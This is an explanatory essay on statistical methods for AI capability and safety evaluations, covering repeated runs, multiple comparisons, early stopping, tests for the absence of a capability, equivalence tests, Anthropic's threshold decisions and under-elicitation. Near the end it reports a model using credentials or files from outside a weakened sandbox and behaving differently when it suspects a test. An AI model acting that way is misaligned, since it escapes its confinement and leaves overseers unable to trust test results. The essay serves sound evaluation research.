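However many times one item is repeated, its effective sample size is at most 1/ρ independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between repeats. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked models to classify each item ten times and estimated that this limit ranged from 1.04 to 3.13 across 42 combinations of model, prompt and data. For the most correlated model on one data set, going from ten to twenty repeats would raise the effective sample size from 1.116 to 1.123.

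Temperature can also raise or lower the success rate itself. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) reports tests in which models received the same safety prompts many times. The failure rate of Gemma 3N E4B rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. On a different set of prompts, the failure rate of GPT-OSS 20B fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were gibberish, not harmful answers.

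Broadwater calculates failure rates as if runs were independent, and acknowledges that this may make the uncertainty look too small. At temperature 0, each model's 9,000 answers came from only 90 prompts. Broadwater also takes the failures at temperature 0 as a sign that models behave randomly even there. Better evidence for this is that, for all four models in the main comparison, fewer prompts were free of failures after many runs than after three. A failure rate of 5.5% does not show randomness, because a model that always fails the same few prompts could have the same rate.

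### Sixteen models and one target

Suppose 16 models all have a success rate of exactly 80%, or very slightly less, and an evaluator tests each one against an 80% target using two-sided 95% intervals. Each model has up to a 2.5% chance of credit. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one earns it is

$$1 - 0.975^{16} \approx 33\%.$$

If an evaluator then announced the smallest credited model, that model would have passed by chance. This is the worst case, because models far below the target are almost never falsely credited, and only those near it add to the risk.

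The Holm correction, published in 1979, limits the chance of even one false credit to α. For each model, the evaluator calculates a p-value, which is the chance that a model exactly at the target would do at least as well. The smallest of the 16 p-values must be at or below α/16, the next at or below α/15, then α/14, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first model whose p-value exceeds its limit and credits only the models before it. The guarantee holds even if the models' results are correlated, as they will be when all the models attempt the same tasks. But it requires valid p-values, so the correction can't fix an analysis that treats correlated runs as independent.

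On AgentFloor's tier A, correcting for testing 16 models changes which model is the smallest credited with reaching the 80% target. With 125 independent runs and α at 2.5%, a model tested alone needs 109 passes, but the best of 16 needs 113. Without the correction, the smallest credited model is Ministral 3 3B, with 110 passes and a p-value of 1.3%. Its p-value is the sixth smallest, so the correction lowers its limit to 2.5%/11, or 0.23%, and it is no longer credited. The smallest credited model is then Gemma 4 E4B, with 4 billion parameters and 120 passes.

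Karmakar and Chatterjee applied the Holm correction to their 96 comparisons with GPT-5, but their table of smallest models uses uncorrected intervals. The correction has to cover every comparison made, including those left out of the write-up. *evalci* enforces this by correcting across all pairs of models, not just a subset the user picks.

Testing against more targets requires no further correction if the evaluator uses the same intervals for all of them, as explained earlier. AgentFloor's 16 models, six tiers and four targets produce 384 verdicts but only 96 intervals. Matching verdicts on four targets are not independent confirmations, because one lucky set of runs raises the lower bound used for all four.

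Changing the target adds comparisons if the evaluator collects new runs for each target, because each new set of runs is another chance to pass by luck. Trying several prompts, scoring rules or temperatures and reporting the one that meets the target has the same effect.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Stopping at a favourable moment raises the rate of false credit, as the earlier example of a repeated 20-run test showed. The same happens when an evaluator adds runs one at a time and stops as soon as the model earns credit. Suppose the target is 80% and the evaluator recalculates the exact one-sided 95% bound after every run. The table shows how often a model with a success rate of exactly 80% will have earned credit by each point.

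| Runs so far | Failures allowed | Chance of credit by this point |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4.4% |
| 22 | 1 | 7.0% |
| 30 | 2 | 8.6% |
| 37 | 3 | 9.8% |
| 44 | 4 | 10.8% |
| 50 | 5 | 11.8% |

After 50 runs, the false-credit rate is more than double the intended 5%, and it keeps rising as the evaluator continues. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) shows the same problem in simulated surveys with no real effect. Checking an ordinary p-value after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500, greatly increased the rate of false findings.

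One remedy is an anytime-valid method, such as the bound from Bhardwaj and colleagues, which holds whenever the evaluator stops. In the survey simulations, one such method kept the rate of false findings below 5%. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applies the idea to leaderboards, with a correction for comparing many models. Using stored results for 395 language models, the method identified the top three on the MMLU exam with 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were clearly too weak and their tests could stop early. It saves much less testing for models close to the top-three cutoff.

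Another approach is to stop testing when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends this for evaluations that aim to describe a model's performance instead of testing a claim about it. The questions then need to come in random order, because if the easy ones come first, stopping early will overstate the model's performance. The evaluation framework Inspect can shuffle the questions but doesn't do so by default.

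For pass/fail results, a run of passes narrows the interval as well as raising the score, so a test that stops at a given interval width tends to stop sooner after good luck. Broadwater suggests sampling each prompt until the estimated failure rate settles, which took roughly 20 to 50 answers. At temperature 0, the estimate for a single prompt may settle almost at once because the answers are nearly identical, but the test could still have too few prompts.

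### Choosing the target after seeing the results

Choosing a target after the test does not invalidate a single lower bound, but it can mislead readers about what the test was for. A developer whose model has a lower bound of 73% can truthfully say that it clears 70%, but if the job needed 80%, it matters more that the test did not show the model reaching 80%. With several tiers, the choice of target also affects where reliability seems to break down, so someone who had seen AgentFloor's scores could choose a target that puts the breakdown after tier A, B or C.

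Even when the target stays fixed, an evaluator can affect the error rate by changing other parts of the evaluation, such as replacing a two-sided interval with a one-sided bound, dropping a task that looks faulty, or leaving out runs that hit a length limit. Each change may be reasonable, but making it only when a model has narrowly missed the target raises the chance of wrongly crediting the model with reaching it.

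The usual remedy is to record the plan before collecting data. For a reliability target, the plan covers the tasks, the models, the number of runs, the target, the method for calculating the bound and what counts as an independent unit. Karmakar and Chatterjee registered in advance the margin of ten percentage points within which they would call a model equivalent to GPT-5, but they don't say that they also registered the four reliability targets.

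Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, give a fuller example. Many language models direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text even when it carries no useful information. Before testing whether Kimi K3, a model that accepts a million tokens, still does this, Rizwan and colleagues published numerical thresholds. They will count the problem as fixed if the first token gets less than 5% of attention at every text length, and as not fixed if it gets more than 20% at any length. They will report anything in between as inconclusive. The thresholds come from published results for another model. The plan, which they describe as a commitment rather than a result, also sets the number of trials.

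Even when a target is fixed in advance, a test needs enough data to show that a model has met it. Rizwan and colleagues will also hide a fact at different depths in a long text and test whether the model can find it. They will count the model's weakness in the middle of the text as fixed if its success rate there is within ten percentage points of its rate at the end. They plan 196 trials at each depth, which gives a margin of error of up to seven points for each rate and up to ten points for the difference. If they compare only the observed rates, a model with a true gap of 12 points could easily pass. To rule that out, they would have to require the whole confidence interval for the gap to lie within ten points, and run several times as many trials.

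## What follows when a model does not clear the target?

If the lower bound on a model's success rate is below the target, this does not show that the model is unable to do the task. Evaluators require the lower bound to reach the target before relying on a model, but to conclude that it lacks a dangerous capability, they should require the upper bound to be below the success rate at which that capability would start to matter.

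### Six passes in twenty runs

Suppose a model passes 6 of 20 runs. The exact one-sided 95% bounds are 14.0% and 50.8%.

| Claim about the success rate | What the claim requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | Lower bound at or above 50% | Not shown |
| Below 50% | Upper bound below 50% | Not shown |
| At least 10% | Lower bound at or above 10% | Shown |

A model with a 50% success rate passes 6 or fewer of 20 runs 5.8% of the time. This is just over the 5% limit, so the observed rate of 30% is not low enough to support the second claim. With 5 passes, the upper bound would be 45.6% and the claim would hold. An evaluator who used the Wilson method would make the claim with 6 passes, because that method gives an upper bound of 48.4%.

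Under both rules, an undetermined result justifies neither relying on this model to succeed half the time nor assuming that it can't.

The third row matters most for misuse. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, defines a model's capability level as the task difficulty at which its success rate falls to a preset value, such as 10%. A low value makes sense because an attacker can try again. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of at least one success. The value can be higher if a failed attempt is expensive or alerts the victim.

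### Testing for the absence of a capability

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats a claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. This is the reliability test with successes and failures swapped. The evaluator assumes that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, and rejects this assumption if a model exactly at the threshold would have as few successes as observed, or fewer, with probability α or less. To show that a success rate is below 10%, an evaluator needs 29 runs without a success, just as a 90% reliability target requires 29 runs without a failure.

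Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive power curves, which give the chance of showing absence for each true success rate. The points below are from the curves for a threshold of 10% and α at 5%.

| Runs | Successes allowed | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 75% | 56% | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 92% | 77% | 32% |
| 100 | 4 | 99.7% | 95% | 44% |

With only 20 runs, the chance is zero. Even if the model never succeeds, the upper bound is 13.9%.

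Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Low power does no harm if the evaluator applies the upper-bound rule, because the result is then undetermined. Evaluators go wrong when they report that a capability is absent because they found too little evidence that it is present.

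#### Stopping early

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, which needs up to 40% fewer runs on average when the model lacks the capability. They base it on the sequential probability ratio test, in which the evaluator keeps a running score of how much better a low success rate explains the results than the threshold rate does.

Take 2% as the low rate and 10% as the threshold. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each success multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. In a simple version of the test, the evaluator claims absence once the score reaches 20. For a model with a 10% success rate, the average multiplier is

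$$0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times \frac{0.98}{0.90} = 1,$$

and for a more capable model it is lower. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) describes the general rule: if a score cannot grow on average under the hypothesis being tested, the evaluator can check it after every observation and reject the hypothesis when it reaches 1/κ. The chance of a false rejection is then at most κ, here 1/20.

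A model that never succeeds reaches a score of 20 after 36 runs. That is 41% fewer than the 61 runs needed for a fixed-length test that gives a model with a true rate of 2% at least an 80% chance of passing. Each success adds about 20 runs. At a true rate of about 5%, the effects of successes and failures on the score nearly cancel out, and the test can go on for a very long time. The evaluator should therefore set a maximum number of runs and call the result undetermined if the test reaches it.

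#### Several capabilities

An evaluator who tests for m capabilities has m chances of wrongly declaring one absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections. Bonferroni's divides α by m, so with five capabilities and a 10% threshold, the evaluator needs 44 runs without a success, instead of 29, to declare each one absent. Simes's sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with 2α/m, and so on. It is less strict, but in its basic form a rejection shows only that at least one capability is below its threshold.

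The evaluator needs neither correction if they make a single claim, that all m capabilities are absent, and make it only when every test passes at level α. If even one capability is present, its test has at most a 5% chance of passing.

In a test for the absence of harm, a strict correction makes it harder to declare a model safe, but when a significant result means danger, it makes the danger harder to detect. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue for experiments that measure how much a model increases people's ability to do harm. They recommend lenient corrections, so that such an increase is not missed, and reporting the uncorrected p-values too.

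### What 520 harmless answers are worth

Rare harms need far more data. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* asks how much a result without any harmful answers should change someone's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either 0.1% of the time or half as often, 0.05%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one. For 520 independent prompts and no harmful answers, it is

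$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77.$$

A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence either way. Someone who began with even odds would now give the higher rate a probability of 44%. The evidence would still be weak if the alternative were a model that never gives a harmful answer, instead of one with half the rate, because the ratio would be 0.59.

To bring the ratio down to a chosen value τ (here a level of evidence, not a reliability target), with p<sub>u</sub> as the higher rate and p<sub>s</sub> as the lower, the evaluator needs

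$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]}$$

prompts, all without a harmful answer. The table gives the number needed to shift the odds towards the lower rate by different factors.

| Rates compared | Twofold shift | Tenfold shift | Hundredfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

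The necessary shift in the odds depends on how bad each error would be and on the starting odds. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, the evaluator needs a hundredfold shift toward the model being safe.

The same 520 prompts are strong evidence about common harms. Getting no harmful answers multiplies the odds of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by 14. Even one harmful answer would favour the lower rate by about seven to one, because a model with a 1% rate would usually give about five. The upper bound for no harmful answers is 0.57%, which also rules out 1% but includes both 0.1% and 0.05%.

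One harmful answer does show that the model can produce such an answer. If the answer is reproducible, no number of harmless answers can outweigh that evidence.

### "No significant difference" is not equivalence

Evaluators also draw negative conclusions when they compare two conditions. Suppose 10 of 20 people succeed at a task with an AI model, and 6 of another 20 succeed without it. The difference of 20 percentage points is not statistically significant, but its approximate 95% interval runs from −10 to +50, so the model may have raised the success rate by as much as 50 points.

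To claim that the model makes no important difference, the evaluator needs to set a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out differences beyond the margin in either direction. The usual method uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the difference is at least the margin in the positive direction, and the other tests the same in the negative direction. The model passes if both possibilities are rejected, which happens when the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. With a margin of 10 points, the experiment above fails because its 90% interval runs from −5 to +45.

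A non-inferiority test checks only that a new model is not worse than the old one by more than the margin, which is enough for someone replacing a large model with a cheaper one. In AgentFloor's tier B, Ministral 3 8B passed 105 of 125 runs and GPT-5 passed 37 of 45. If the runs were independent, the 90% interval for Ministral's lead would be −9 to +13 points. With the benchmark's ten-point margin, Ministral would narrowly pass as non-inferior but not as equivalent, because it might be 13 points better. The true uncertainty is larger because the tier has only five tasks.

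These tests need many runs. If two models both have an 80% success rate, an evaluator needs about 200 independent runs of each to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority within ten percentage points, and about 790 of each to show it within five. Showing equivalence with the same probability takes about 270 runs of each model for the ten-point margin and about 1,100 for the five-point margin.

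When an experiment on harmful assistance finds no significant effect, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests with bounds set in advance to reflect policy needs. They consider missing a real danger worse than a false alarm, so they also ask for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Their example of such an effect is a fivefold increase in success. If 5% of people succeed unaided, detecting a rise to 25% with 95% power takes roughly 77 people per group, compared with 47 for the more common 80% power.

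For harmful assistance, only an increase in people's ability to do the harmful task is dangerous, so a one-sided test against the upper margin seems more suitable than a full equivalence test. A model that makes people worse at a harmful task should not fail a safety test for that reason.

A small test can still be inconclusive after a margin has been chosen. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive AI judges are to the wording of their prompts, treats differences below 0.02 in its score as practically unimportant. It says this threshold was set after the first judge's results were in. An earlier version with three judges reported no effect on factuality judgements. With 24 judges, only four results on that task fell within the threshold, while 13 came from samples too small to detect effects of the size they reported.

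### How Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a threshold

In system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks, developers say whether the model has crossed thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. In its recent cards, Anthropic does not rely on a confidence bound alone to decide this.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, covers two levels of chemical and biological capability. CB-1 is the ability to help make known weapons, and CB-2 is the ability to help develop new ones. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company explains that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still has several of the weaknesses that kept that model from reaching CB-2, which limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it holds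 its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty".

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports results for teams that used the model on biological research problems. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision.

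The second threshold is a twofold acceleration of AI research and development. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic says that it has not seen a sustained doubling attributable to AI, the model is far from replacing its researchers, and external tests gave consistent results. For Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. Anthropic still concluded that internal use of the model did not double its rate of progress.

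Mowshowitz objects that these figures cannot rule out a factor of 2, and he is right about the statistics. The lower and upper bounds leave open whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. For a threshold meant to give early warning, the cautious choice is to use the upper bound, which is above 2.

Anthropic has a partial defence, because the threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Applying that share to the extra speed lowers the estimate from 1.88 to about 1.7, and the upper bound from 2.28 to about 2.0. This rough adjustment still leaves the upper bound at the threshold.

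The interval also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of analysis. METR's own estimate was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

METR, an outside reviewer, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.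 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions as a way to protect commercial secrets and to avoid giving other developers a roadmap for going faster, but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

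Anthropic eventually declared the threshold met, on other grounds. Its policy applies when the company either observes or expects the specified acceleration. Mowshowitz quotes an updated stock-market filing, dated the day after Mythos 5.2's release, in which Anthropic says it based the decision on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones.

Some judgement is unavoidable because, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, thresholds can be abstract and evaluators often have to use substitute tasks. They can't test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with AI, so they can instead test whether a model helps someone pass an exam on making a pathogen. Developers can still make their judgements easier to check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for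 chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, how many runs they made and how uncertain the results are. It also asks what evidence would overturn the conclusion, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. A developer who followed this standard would answer Mowshowitz's question about CB-2 before the test.

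### When better tools would change the result

An upper bound applies to the model as tested, with a particular prompt, set of tools and amount of effort. If these are inadequate, the measured success rate can be far below what the model could achieve, which evaluators call under-elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one type of flaw. With new supporting software from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

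More runs of the original set-up would not have revealed this. Five successes in 100 independent runs give an upper bound of about 10%, and 50 in 1,000 give about 6%. The extra runs make the estimate more precise but do not move the upper bound closer to 71%.

Under-elicitation matters less when someone wants to rely on a model, because they can test it with the prompt and tools they will use. Mistral Small's 16% on AgentFloor's tier B is a fair warning to anyone using the same test program. But if the suspected mismatch in tool-call format caused the low score, the score does not show that the model cannot chain two calls.

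Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. Taken literally, this is too strong, since some small, old models are clearly incapable of dangerous work. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess how existing models could be misused, if the evaluators were better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, for instance by using versions without safety training or by training the model on the task. They doubt that current evaluations meet this condition. The condition would be even harder to meet for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

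A positive control can show how much a negative result is worth. The evaluator applies the same procedure to a model known to have the capability and records how often it succeeds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls this rate q₁, and the rate at which the procedure appears to succeed on models with acceptable risk q₀. A negative result from one attempt then has a likelihood ratio of

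$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, the ratio is one ninth, and a single negative result is substantial evidence of safety. If q₀ is 85% instead, the ratio is two thirds, and a single negative result is weak evidence. An attempt here is a complete campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has made one attempt. The paper notes that developers almost never report q₁.

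Positive controls work less well if the tested model recognises the test and behaves differently. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them. Assuming 1,800 independent scenarios, the 95% Wilson interval is about 2.4% to 4.0%. This interval does not account for the possibility that the model behaves differently outside tests. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

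Evaluators can allow for under-elicitation by requiring a gap between the upper bound and the level of concern. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers who claim a model is incapable must show a large safety margin, because better supporting software could later make it more dangerous. In its discussion of inability arguments, the UK's AI Security Institute similarly says that confidence in such a claim should fall as test results approach the threshold. The size of the gap is a matter of judgement. An upper bound of 5% and a level of concern of 10% would allow for better tools to double the success rate, but the new software in the GPT-4 Turbo example multiplied the success rate by 14.
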